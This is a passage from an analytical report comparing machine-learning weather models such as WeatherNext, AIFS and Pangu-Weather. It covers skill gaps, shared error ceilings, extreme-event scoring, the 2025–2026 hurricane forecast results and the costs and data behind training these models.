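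Dividing by a rate of progress turns the 12 hours into years. Physics-based forecasting has traditionally gained about one day of range per decade. WeatherNext 3 gained its six hours in 12 to 15 months, depending on how one dates the two models. This gives

$$\frac{12\ \text{hours}}{24\ \text{hours per decade}} = 5\ \text{years}$$

at the traditional pace, and

$$\frac{12\ \text{hours}}{6\ \text{hours}} \times (1\ \text{to}\ 1.25\ \text{years}) = 2\ \text{to}\ 2.5\ \text{years}$$

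at Google's recent pace. The same gap looks half as large, or less, when the field is moving faster.

The calculation assumes that the 10% is real and that hours of range rise in proportion to the percentage. The second assumption seems reasonable. If each 5% reduction applies to what is left after the previous one, 10% comes to 12.3 hours instead of 12. Huawei's first paper on Pangu-Weather gave a similar rate, equating errors about 10% lower with 10 to 15 hours of range. Siegert found that changes of about 0.5% or less corresponded to under an hour for most of the forecast; at Google's rate, 0.5% corresponds to 36 minutes. But the rate varies with the variable and the lead time, and by day ten Siegert's small changes corresponded to up to two hours.

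The calculation also assumes that ECMWF would advance at one of these two speeds. It might go faster, because it can learn from Google's published design, as it did from GraphCast's when it built the first AIFS. Google would also keep improving. The two to two and a half years therefore measure the size of the gap and don't predict when ECMWF will close it.

If WeatherNext 3 is 10% better than ECMWF's AIFS ENS v2 and 5% better than WeatherNext 2, then AIFS ENS v2 is about 5%, or another six hours, behind WeatherNext 2, a model from 2025. This estimate is rough because the comparison with WeatherNext 2 used forecasts for 2024, while the one with AIFS ENS v2 used forecasts for the summer of 2026. AIFS ENS is also closer to WeatherNext 2 in the station results.

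### Do the models share a ceiling?

The models might score similarly because they are all close to a limit that has little to do with the quality of their networks, rather than because they are similarly good.

One reason is that most of them start from an ECMWF analysis. If the analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, every model that starts from it inherits the mistake. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the mistake then grows, even in a perfect model. A simple example shows what this does to the scores. Suppose the shared error is $s$ and each model adds an error of its own, $m$, that is unrelated to it. Then

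$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{s^2 + m^2}$$

Suppose two models share an error of 30 metres in the height of the 500 hPa level, and model A adds an independent error of 10 metres while model B adds one of 20. Their root-mean-square errors are then 31.6 and 36.1 metres, so B's score is only 14% worse than A's, although its own error is twice as large.

The choice of score can narrow the differences further, because models that minimise squared error have the same target, the average of the possible outcomes. At long ranges, both that average and the forecasts approach the normal weather for the season. In WeatherBench 2, the scores of the ECMWF and NeuralGCM ensembles approached those of a forecast based only on past years by the end of two weeks.

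Learned and physics-based models tend to make large errors on the same days. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the daily errors of Pangu-Weather and the IFS in six-day forecasts over Europe. Both models forecast the weather of 6 February 2023 badly. Rasp and colleagues found another shared failure around 19 March 2020, but the learned models did well on a day in August 2020 when the IFS did badly. Much, but not all, of the difficulty is therefore common to all the models.

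Rasp and colleagues also cite estimates that forecasts of mid-latitude weather are useful for about 10 days, with a theoretical limit of about 15. By those estimates, roughly half of the remaining five days would come from better models and half from better starting states, so a team that improves only the forecast model could gain about two and a half days. Google's 12-hour advantage, if real, is about a fifth of that.

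WP-MIP tests the effect of the starting state directly, because one of its two sets of forecasts starts every model from the same analysis. When each centre ran its physics-based model from its own analysis, the IFS beat all the others. When all of these models started from ECMWF's analysis, every other model improved, and the German one became indistinguishable from the IFS. The German model's disadvantage had therefore come from its starting state.

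The results for learned models are less clear. The Canadian and American ones also improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, mostly between days three and seven. They may have improved because that analysis is better, or because it resembles their training data, which included ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses. The German learned model could separate these explanations, because it trained on neither. If ECMWF's analysis improves its forecasts too, resemblance to the training data can't be the reason. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues were still waiting for those forecasts when they wrote their paper.

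Models that depend on the same data can still differ in accuracy. All five of Siegert's models started from ERA5, but some were clearly better than others in forecasts one and five days ahead. WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS both depend on ECMWF's analysis, and Google measured a gap of about 10% between them, although WeatherNext 3 also uses newer satellite images.

The ceiling therefore matters most late in the forecast. A tie at day ten, like the one between Aurora and Pangu-Weather, is weak evidence that two teams are equally capable, and scores from the first five days are better evidence. The ceiling also limits how far any one team can pull ahead, because better engineering can remove only the error that comes from the forecast model. When ECMWF reduces the rest by improving its analysis, every team that starts from that analysis benefits.

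### Record-breaking weather

Average scores can also hide differences between models in extreme weather. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extreme Weather Bench* that a global RMSE reveals little about a single heat wave, because it averages the error there with errors everywhere else. Their common test covers heat waves, freezes, severe storms and other events from 2020 to 2024. Google's comparison with AIFS ENS scores rain only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier falls were too rare to score reliably, so it doesn't show how well the models forecast heavy rain.

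Researchers disagree about how well learned models handle extremes. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that HRES beat the learned models on record-breaking events. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used WeatherBench 2's forecasts for 2020 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring method. Zhang and colleagues scored the forecasts only on occasions when a record fell. This favours models that predict extremes often, because their false alarms aren't counted.

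Biegert and colleagues included every day and measured how much information each forecast contained. If a model always predicts 36 degrees before a day of 40, its forecast is wrong but still useful, because a forecaster who knows about this error can correct it. At each location, they used the relationship between a model's forecasts and the actual weather to turn each forecast into a set of probabilities. They then scored these probabilities with a version of the CRPS that counts only values beyond a chosen threshold.

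By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and forecast range. For weather above the 99th percentile, FuXi was best in 28.2% of cases, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. These scores measure what the models could achieve after correction, and Biegert and colleagues fitted the corrections to the same year that they scored. In a check with Pangu-Weather and HRES that used corrections from earlier years, however, the ranking stayed largely the same.

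In parallel work on record-breaking weather in 2022, HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora were started from the same analyses. HRES performed best on days with records, but across all days it was best only at short ranges and not consistently ahead. The learned models predicted records less often than HRES did, so most of their errors were misses, while most of HRES's were false alarms.

Both findings can therefore be right. The learned models often show signs of an extreme event but understate its strength, so anyone who uses their numbers without adjusting them will issue too few warnings. HRES can also understate extremes. When the temperature at Sodankylä in Finland dropped to −29 degrees in February 2023, Pangu-Weather showed signs of the cold earlier than the IFS, but both forecasts were much too warm.

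The first learned models differ little in how they handle extremes. Huawei, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all trained networks to minimise an average error, and all three companies' models predicted too few record-breaking events.

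## Hurricane forecasts, where one team did pull ahead

Hurricane forecasts are the strongest evidence that the teams were not always close in skill. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms better than the US National Hurricane Center did at most forecast ranges, and it predicted their strength nearly as well. ECMWF's AIFS also predicted the paths very well, but its forecasts of strength were useless.

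### How the Center keeps score

The National Hurricane Center forecasts storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours it predicts the position of each storm's centre and the storm's intensity, at eight ranges from 12 hours to five days. Intensity means the strongest surface wind sustained for one minute. After the season, the Center compares these forecasts with the "best track", its analysts' final record of each storm's path and strength. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), and intensity error is the difference in wind speed, in knots.

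Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so the Center also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, give the formula as

$$s_f = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

where $e_f$ is the error of the forecast and $e_b$ the error of the baseline. The baseline is a statistical model that uses the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms, but nothing about the present state of the atmosphere. A forecast no better than this has a skill of zero. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track forecast for 48 hours ahead had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline 190.6, which gives a skill of 72%.

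The 2025 Atlantic season shows why the baseline matters. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, the highest, and many storms strengthened suddenly. For official intensity forecasts 60 hours or more ahead, errors were 40% to 50% above their five-year average. But the baseline's errors rose more, by up to 90%, so the Center's skill stayed near its record high.

The Center compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so having no forecasts for difficult storms can't improve a model's score. Google's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so comparisons that include it leave out those storms. On this smaller set, the official 48-hour track error in the Atlantic is 49.2 nautical miles instead of 53.4. The Center also allows for the hours a global model takes to deliver a forecast. At noon, forecasters may have only the 06:00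 run, so the Center shifts that run to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon, and scores the shifted version.

### The 2025 season

The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. Google's forecast is the mean of its ensemble. HCCA is a consensus forecast, which combines several models and corrects for their past errors.

| Basin | Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
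|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic | Google | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic | HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Atlantic | ECMWF's IFS | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific | Official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific | Google | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
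| Eastern Pacific | HCCA | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | ECMWF's IFS | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |

In the Atlantic, Google's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones from 24 to 72 hours. The gap in skill was small. At 72 hours, Google's skill was 77% and the Center's was 72%. Cangialosi and colleagues write that Google "slightly outperformed" the Center from 12 to 72 hours. At five days the official forecast was a little better than Google's. In the eastern Pacific the two were about level for the first day and a half. Google then pulled ahead, and its error at four days was 27% smaller.

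Google's advantage over ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, was larger. In the Atlantic, Google's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the IFS's two-day forecasts, though the two models nearly tied at five days. In the eastern Pacific, Google's four-day forecasts were about as accurate as IFS forecasts made a little over two days ahead. The results at the longest ranges are the least certain because the comparison includes only 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic and 49 for the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

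Google did less well on intensity. The next table gives average errors in knots and includes a version of HAFS, a fine-grid regional model that NOAA built for hurricanes.

| Basin | Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic | Google | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Atlantic | HAFS | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
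| Atlantic | ECMWF's IFS | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Atlantic | No-skill baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | Official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific | Google | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Eastern Pacific | HAFS | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Eastern Pacific | ECMWF's IFS | 12.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Eastern Pacific | No-skill baseline | 11.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 24.3 |

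Google beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at only three of the eight ranges (36, 48 and 60 hours), each time by less than a knot. In the eastern Pacific, Google lost to the official forecast at all eight ranges, and to at least one version of HAFS from 60 hours onwards.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from a Miami television station, reported that Google's model beat the official intensity forecast "across most forecast periods", which the Center's tables don't support for either ocean. The article also says that AI beat the official forecast at nearly every range. That claim is better supported if it refers to Atlantic tracks, where Google's model beat it at seven of the eight ranges.

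The official forecast is also not fully independent of Google's model. In 2025 the Center used AI models in its live work for the first time, so Google's model may have made the official forecasts more accurate. The Center also has ties to the model's development, since Cangialosi and Martinez helped write Google's paper on it. The Center scores forecasts by fixed rules, which leaves little room for favouritism, but a test by outsiders is still useful.

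In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), mainly at the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, scored ensembles by how densely the members clustered around the storm's actual position. Across 41 storms from around the world in 2025, Google's newer design, the Functional Generative Network, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, on about 90% and GenCast on only 61%. GenCast beat ENS on 78%, so Google's older model was also well ahead of ENS at forecasting storm tracks.

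### Why AIFS failed on intensity

The Center's tables leave out AIFS, but Local 10 published a comparison that includes it, by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and Mark DeMaria. The comparison covers the Atlantic and Pacific together. AIFS, like Google's model, had smaller track errors than the official forecast, but it showed no skill in forecasting intensity.

ECMWF found the same weakness in its own tests. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIFS's winds for the storms of 2025 were on average almost 29 knots too weak. With an error of that size, a 90-knot hurricane would appear in the forecast as a 61-knot tropical storm.

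A model can forecast track well and intensity badly because the two depend on different things. Large-scale winds steer a storm, and a coarse grid captures those well. A storm's intensity depends much more on processes in and around its core, which is too small for a grid with points 28 km apart to resolve. The IFS also had little or no intensity skill in 2025, so the problem is not limited to machine learning. Forecasters have traditionally used global models for track and regional models like HAFS for intensity.

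Learned models also reproduce ERA5's weak cyclone winds, and training on long chains of steps makes this worse. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a model with the same multi-step training as the operational AIFS forecast tracks much better than the IFS, but its winds were far too weak. A version without that training kept most of the improvement in tracks and was about as good as the IFS on intensity, and better beyond 36 hours. ECMWF could have reduced the problem by changing its training, with some loss of track accuracy, but its intensity forecasts would still have been far behind Google's.

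### Cyclone records as a training target

Google's solution was to train on records of real storms as well as on analyses. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, WeatherNext Cyclones, a Functional Generative Network. The records come from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks with nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years. The archive takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes for the analyses.

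IBTrACS is a table of positions and wind speeds, whereas the network produces maps, so Google converted the table into maps. The first marks where the storms are. For a single storm, the value at each grid point is

$$E = \exp\!\left(-\frac{g^2}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad \ell = 120\ \text{km}$$

where $g$ is the distance to the storm's centre. The value is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of 120 km and 0.14 at 240 km. Further maps hold the storm's properties, such as its maximum wind, central pressure and size. Every point within 120 km of the centre gets the same recorded value. Training ignores these maps everywhere else, because there is no storm there to measure.

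The network predicts the cyclone maps together with the ordinary weather, and training lowers the CRPS on both. If a storm has winds of 120 knots but the strongest wind in the analysis is 70, a network trained only on analyses gets the best score by predicting 70. Google's network has to put 70 in its wind map and 120 in its cyclone map. To forecast the storm, a tracking program follows the peak in the first map from one step to the next and reads the wind speed from the other.

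Chalumeau and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They measured storm strength from the ordinary wind maps of Google's design, without the separate cyclone maps, and found that the winds were too weak by about as much as GenCast's.

The storm records are used only as a training target, not as input, so the network must estimate a storm's strength from the coarse analysis alone. Meteorologists had generally assumed that this required a much finer grid. Google DeepMind reports that a smaller version with grid points 111 km apart also performs well, and says the reason is an open research question. Coarse weather data evidently contain information about a storm's strength, even though they miss its strongest winds.

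Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Five days ahead, its average track error was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ENS. Its five-day forecasts were as accurate as ENS forecasts with about 30 hours less lead time. Only a small part of that advantage came from the cyclone records, which added about six hours of range in the longer forecasts. Most of the rest presumably came from better forecasts of the weather around the storm.

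The records mattered much more for intensity. Three days ahead, the model's intensity error was 3.75 knots smaller than HAFS's, an improvement Alet and colleagues equate with ten years of progress in physics-based forecasting. The model's CRPS for intensity was also less than half of GenCast's at many lead times, even after they tried to correct GenCast's winds with a formula that estimates a storm's wind from its central pressure.

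The older models were still useful alongside Google's. Alet and colleagues added Google's model to the Center's consensus forecasts, which average several models, and chose its weight using storms from 2022. The track error fell by 28% on average and the intensity error by 6%. In the best mix, Google's model had 75% of the weight for latitude and 89% for longitude, but only 42% for intensity, with the other models making up the rest.

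### The 2026 season and the open release

Google was ahead again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Google had the best track forecasts of any publicly available model, with errors up to 30% smaller than the Center's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the best. Franklin's figures did not include either of ECMWF's models.

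A forecast with a lower average error is not always more useful, because officials deciding whether to order an evacuation also need one that doesn't change direction every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September, Google's forecasts had the smallest track errors overall but jumped around from one run to the next. Franklin thought the Center had settled on the right track sooner.

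Rivals could read about Google's method long before they could run the model. A preprint was already available when Google launched its public forecast site in June 2025, Madhyamam Online reported. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the *Nature* paper describes the code supplied as "high-level". Google did not release the full code and weights until 6 August 2026, about 14 months after the launch. The release included the model from the 2025 season, the later WeatherNext 2, and a small version that runs on a single processor in a free online notebook.

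Three days earlier, ECMWF had published its own fix. Maier-Gerber and colleagues, working with researchers at Cambridge, left AIFS unchanged and trained a second system to correct its intensity forecasts. One part applies decision trees to figures such as the storm's predicted track and strength. The other is a small neural network that takes the predicted wind, temperature and humidity around the storm as input. They trained both parts on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested them on storms from 2025.

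The correction cut the average wind bias from about −29 knots to about −2. The typical error fell by two-thirds, to around 11 knots, and was statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's model. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23, which was also comparable with the leading AI forecasts. ECMWF reached about the same accuracy with a simpler method, though it also relied on records of past storms.

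This was a test on past storms. ECMWF built the first version on AIFS's single forecast, but hurricane forecasters rely mostly on ensembles. ECMWF has also applied the prototype to its ensemble, for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, but had not yet trained a version on ensemble forecasts. In August, it was still working on a live system.

### How the lead compares with AlphaFold's

Google's lead was large only by some comparisons. Its intensity forecasts were far better than those of AIFS and the IFS, but the Center's forecasters matched or beat them at most ranges. Its track forecasts were clearly better than those of the physics-based models, but AIFS also beat the official track forecast. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, was well ahead of every other group's system on the main problem in its field.

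Google's lead on intensity lasted about 14 months, from June 2025 to August 2026, if ECMWF's test on past storms counts as catching up. If only live forecasts count, ECMWF has still not caught up after two hurricane seasons. But Google may not be extending its lead very fast. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3's track and intensity forecasts for cyclones were only slightly better than WeatherNext 2's, although its forecasts of storm size improved more.

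Secrecy explains little of Google's lead. The preprint and the storm records were public from the start. Other groups couldn't run or adapt the model until Google released the weights, but ECMWF had already matched its intensity scores by then.

Fewer groups were working on hurricane forecasts, which probably mattered more. Developers built the main global models to forecast the weather in general, and their common test, WeatherBench, provides little information about hurricanes. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone track and intensity, appeared in January 2026, seven months after Google's launch. Google had some competition. *TC-Next* (2026), a paper on another cyclone model, cites FuXi-TC, an August 2025 system that combines deep learning with a physics-based model. But ECMWF, the strongest rival in general forecasting, had not yet corrected AIFS's intensity forecasts when Google's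 model went live.

When ECMWF took up the problem, two fairly ordinary machine-learning methods were enough to match Google on past storms. This suggests Google was ahead partly because it had chosen the target earlier. ECMWF has not reported when it began work on the correction, so the 14 months could reflect a late start as much as the difficulty of the task.

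## What it takes to build such a model: data, computing and people

Keisler's model cost about $370 to train. Pangu-Weather took more than 2,000 times as many processor-days, but a large technology company could easily afford that. The training data and much of the software were free. Low costs explain how so many teams could enter the field, but not why they all entered it in 2022.

### Free data

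ECMWF produces ERA5 for the Copernicus Climate Change Service, a European Union programme, and anyone can download it from the service's online Climate Data Store. Keisler, Nvidia, Huawei and the GenCast team all used that store. Lam and colleagues note that the ECMWF data they used carries a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets people use and adapt the data, even commercially, as long as they credit the source.

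The public therefore paid for the data that the companies trained on. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* credits "decades of investment" in such datasets but gives no cost for ERA5. It describes ERA5 as the default training data for most of the world's leading AI weather models.

ERA5 is free but awkward to handle. Bi and colleagues put the whole archive at over 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). The data store divides it into single maps to make downloading easier. Training one of Pangu-Weather's networks takes about 60 terabytes of data. Keisler needed only 2.1 terabytes because he took every third hour on a one-degree grid. He saved his download in Google's cloud as a single large array that a training program could read directly.

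ECMWF and its member states have since done this preparation for other teams. They offer more than 150 ready-made training datasets, based on ERA5 and other sources. They keep copies at several European supercomputing centres because, according to ECMWF, training runs efficiently only when the data is stored close to the processors.

Some of ECMWF's other data was harder to get, which hindered the testing of the models but not their training. ECMWF's data-handling systems were down from September to November 2022, so Huawei could not download all the IFS forecasts it wanted for comparison. It took some scores from WeatherBench instead and read others off the graphs in Nvidia's paper. The GenCast team found that ENS forecasts starting at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC were not free to download.

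### The cost of training

The table lists the training hardware and time each team reported. A device-day is one processor running for one day. The number of authors on each paper roughly indicates team size.

| Model | Processors | Time | Device-days | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 1 Nvidia A100 | 5.5 days | 5.5 | 1 |
| FourCastNet | 64 Nvidia A100s | About 16 hours | About 43 | 13 |
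| Pangu-Weather, one network | 192 Nvidia V100s | 16 days | 3,072 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather, all four networks | 192 Nvidia V100s | 64 days, if trained in turn | 12,288 | 6 |
| GraphCast | 32 Google TPU v4s | About 4 weeks | About 900 | 18 |
| GenCast | 32 Google TPU v5s | About 5 days | About 160 | 12 |
| AIFS (2024 version) | 64 Nvidia A100s | About 1 week | About 450 | 16 |

Huawei trained four networks for Pangu-Weather, and each took 16 days on 192 processors, or 3,072 device-days. The paper gives this figure for "each full training procedure", which is easy to misread as covering all four networks. The notes that Bi and colleagues published with the code confirm that each network took about 3,000 device-days.

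Device-days on different chips aren't equivalent. The V100 is older and slower than the A100, and Google's TPUs are a different type of processor. Three of the models used A100s, so their costs are easier to compare. Keisler's $370 works out at about $67 per device-day. At that price, training would have cost about $2,900 for FourCastNet, $30,000 for AIFS and $830,000 for Pangu-Weather. The Pangu-Weather figure is probably too high because V100s are older.

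These figures cover only the final training run, not salaries, storage or failed experiments. Keisler mentions many small experiments. Google DeepMind trained four versions of GraphCast, on data ending in different years. If each took four weeks, they used about 3,600 device-days in total. The full cost of a project could therefore be many times the figure in the table.

Still, these amounts of computing are small for a weather centre or a large company. Pathak and colleagues estimated that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as one ten-day IFS ensemble forecast with 50 members. A team with more processors can finish sooner. Kurth and colleagues trained FourCastNet in 67 minutes on 3,072 processors (about 144 device-days).

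More computing did not reliably produce a better model. GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on nearly all of Huawei's published targets with less than a tenth of the device-days, though on newer chips. GenCast used even fewer device-days, partly because it trained on a one-degree grid for about 3.5 of its five days and on the 0.25-degree grid only for the rest. It also trained only on single forecast steps, not on long chains of them as GraphCast did.

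Even so, computing limited the teams. Huawei stopped after 100 passes through the training data because its budget allowed no more, although all four networks were still improving. Its researchers expected a deeper network to do better. They also wanted to give the model weather from more than one time, but lacked the computing power. Lam and colleagues describe GraphCast as the largest version they could practically fit on their hardware. Huawei later found it could train a "lite" version with 1% of the data and computing, though this version cannot match the full model.

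### Keisler's model

ECMWF's history of the field describes Keisler as "an individual without affiliation intrigued by the topic". His paper, *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, credits two earlier weather models and the 2021 paper on simulating physical systems with graph networks as major sources of inspiration. He built his model with JAX, a free software library, and two free add-ons for neural networks and graphs. Google DeepMind used the same three tools for GraphCast.

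Keisler rented one A100 from Google's cloud service and trained the model in three rounds, lasting 3.5 days, one day and one day. The first round used a two-degree grid and forecasts of up to four steps. The second and third used the one-degree grid, with forecasts of up to eight and twelve steps respectively. Starting on the coarser grid gave better results than training on the finer one throughout, though Keisler said he did not understand why.

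Memory was Keisler's main constraint. Training a model on a chain of forecasts normally means storing the intermediate results of every step, which can fill the processor's memory. Keisler used a technique called checkpointing, which discards many of these results and recalculates them as needed. This takes longer but allows a larger model and longer chains. The finished model takes up 27 megabytes and makes a five-day forecast in less than a second.

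On past weather, the model generally beat the American physics-based system, the Global Forecast System (GFS). Keisler then trained a second version on 712 GFS forecasts from 2021, which the American weather agency NOAA provides free, and connected it to the live GFS. NOAA publishes each GFS forecast in stages, taking about 20 minutes to release three days' worth. Keisler's program took each stage as it appeared and extended it by three days. In one example from January 2022, it showed how part of the new forecast would differ from the previous forecast, 22 minutes before NOAA published that part.

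So one person with a few hundred dollars could match a national weather service on some measures. But Keisler did not beat ECMWF, and building a leading model took the resources of a well-equipped laboratory. He listed a finer grid, such as 0.25 degrees, as his first next step, and the teams that used one had more people and far more computing. GraphCast, the closest to Keisler's model in design, took about 160 times as many device-days.

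### How ECMWF caught up

In 2021 ECMWF published a ten-year plan for machine learning, and in 2022 it began running courses on the subject for weather forecasters. Most of this work aimed to improve the IFS, its existing forecast model. Replacing that model became a serious goal only after the results of 2022.

In the summer of 2023, ECMWF's council backed a four-year Machine Learning Project. Part of the project was to build a model from the published papers, first matching the existing models and then surpassing them. The first version of AIFS was making live forecasts by October 2023, within months of the first prototype work. ECMWF also aimed to run an operational ensemble within two years, a goal it met in July 2025.

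ECMWF was able to reuse a lot from GraphCast in *AIFS*. The first version used the same kind of mesh as GraphCast, but with about 10,000 points, a quarter as many. The later version also followed GraphCast's training method. It trained first on single six-hour steps, then on chains of steps that grew by one step every 1,000 updates until they reached 72 hours.

The 2024 version of AIFS scored much closer to GraphCast than to the IFS in forecasts for 2022. Each of the two learned models led for weeks at a time. ECMWF attributes their similarity to shared training data and similar training methods. The one-degree version from October 2023, which ECMWF built within its first few months of work, was already almost as good as the 2024 version in the upper air, but much worse at the surface, where fine detail matters more.

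ECMWF was unusually well placed to catch up. It had made ERA5, it produced the analysis that every model running in real time needed, and it already had the software to test forecasts and send them to users. It also employed researchers who had worked on learned forecasts since 2018. An organisation without these advantages would probably have taken longer, even with the same papers to follow.

### Sharing models and software

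With a model's trained weights, a rival group can run the model instead of building its own from the published paper. ECMWF made the companies' models easier to use by releasing ai-models, a free program that runs Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, GraphCast and others in the same way. Researchers could then compare models without a supercomputer and without learning a different system for each one.

Huawei shared less than Google DeepMind. Lam and colleagues released GraphCast's code and weights. Huawei released Pangu-Weather's weights but described the network only in pseudocode, an outline of a program that a computer cannot run. To and colleagues found in *Architectural insights into and training methodology optimization of Pangu-Weather* that the versions other people had posted online were incomplete or hard to modify. Nvidia, a competitor, has since filled some of this gap. Its *Pangu Weather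 for Global Weather Forecasting* gives instructions for training the full model and a light version with Nvidia's free toolkit.

ECMWF did the most to share the means to build new models. It rewrote the code behind AIFS as Anemoi, a free software framework that it introduced in 2024 and develops with European weather services. Anemoi covers every step from preparing the data to training a model and running it live. Its first demonstration was a model that had a finer grid over the Nordic countries and also learned from data for the rest of the world. Germany's weather service used Anemoi to build AICON, its own operational learned model. By 2025, more than 12 of ECMWF's member states were using and contributing to the framework.

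All this made it easier to enter the field after 2022, but it doesn't explain the first group of models, which appeared before any of it was available.

### People in common

The teams also drew on a small community of researchers. Lam and colleagues thank Keisler and three ECMWF researchers who later co-wrote *AIFS*: Matthew Chantry, Zied Ben Bouallègue and Peter Dueben. Dueben had helped create the first WeatherBench. Stephan Rasp, the lead author of that benchmark, gave Keisler feedback on his model and later led work on WeatherBench 2 and WeatherNext 3 at Google.

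Several of the companies' researchers had worked on weather before. Four of GraphCast's authors, including Lam, had co-written a 2021 paper on predicting rain from radar images. Nvidia's FourCastNet team included academics from Rice University, among them Ashesh Chattopadhyay, who had already published on learned weather forecasts. The team also included researchers from Berkeley Lab, Caltech, Purdue and the University of Michigan. By 2021, Jonathan Weyn, who had built one of the two models that inspired Keisler, had co-written a paper on short-range rain forecasts at Microsoft.

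These names come from author lists, citations and acknowledgements, which show who worked together or advised whom, but not how much anyone learned from it. They are also mostly American and European. Bi and colleagues all listed Huawei's cloud computing division as their affiliation, and the ideas they say they used came from published work. Huawei's early success suggests that a team could build a leading model without personal ties to the others.

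### Why the companies entered and published

The companies' papers give scientific and practical reasons for working on the weather, but barely mention business. Pathak and colleagues emphasised FourCastNet's speed. A model that runs in seconds can produce ensembles with thousands of members, which could help with disaster response and wind energy. They presented FourCastNet as an addition to physics-based models that might eventually replace them. The paper was also good publicity for Nvidia's processors, and the follow-up, which used 3,072 of them, even more so, although neither paper gives this as a reason.

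Huawei's researchers wanted to settle whether AI could beat physics-based forecasting. They compared weather models to the large models then transforming language and image processing, and expected more data and more powerful computers to improve results. Huawei rents out computing, so it has an obvious interest in such a result.

Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described weather as one example of a broader problem, and hoped that learned simulators would also help with climate, ecology, energy, agriculture and other complex systems. They did not present GraphCast as a replacement for traditional forecasting, which supplied the data it depended on. ECMWF's motive is the easiest to identify, because its job is to produce the best forecasts it can, and its member states benefit from sharing the tools.

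None of the companies explains in these papers why it published its method instead of keeping it secret, though Keisler hoped that his work would "stimulate follow-up efforts". Publishing let Huawei claim that it was the first to beat physics-based forecasting, and the claim was more valuable because anyone could check it against public data. The companies may also have expected to earn more from computing services or reputation than from the model itself. That would fit what they did, but their papers don't confirm it.

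### Why nobody did it sooner

If training cost so little, someone could in principle have built a competitive model before 2022. ERA5 was available in 2018, when ECMWF tried a learned model on a very coarse version of it. Either something other than the cost of training changed after that, or nobody had tried hard enough before.

Processors had improved, and their memory mattered more than their price. Keisler used an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. Of the two earlier models he considered best, one had used a V100 with 16 or 32 gigabytes and the other a consumer graphics card with 11. The larger memory made room for extra detail, which he credited with part of his success.

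Newer hardware was not essential, though. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on 192 V100s, the same type of chip that Weyn and colleagues had used in 2020. Most university groups could not have obtained that many, but a large company could have. Such a company could have attempted something similar two years earlier if it had known what network to train.

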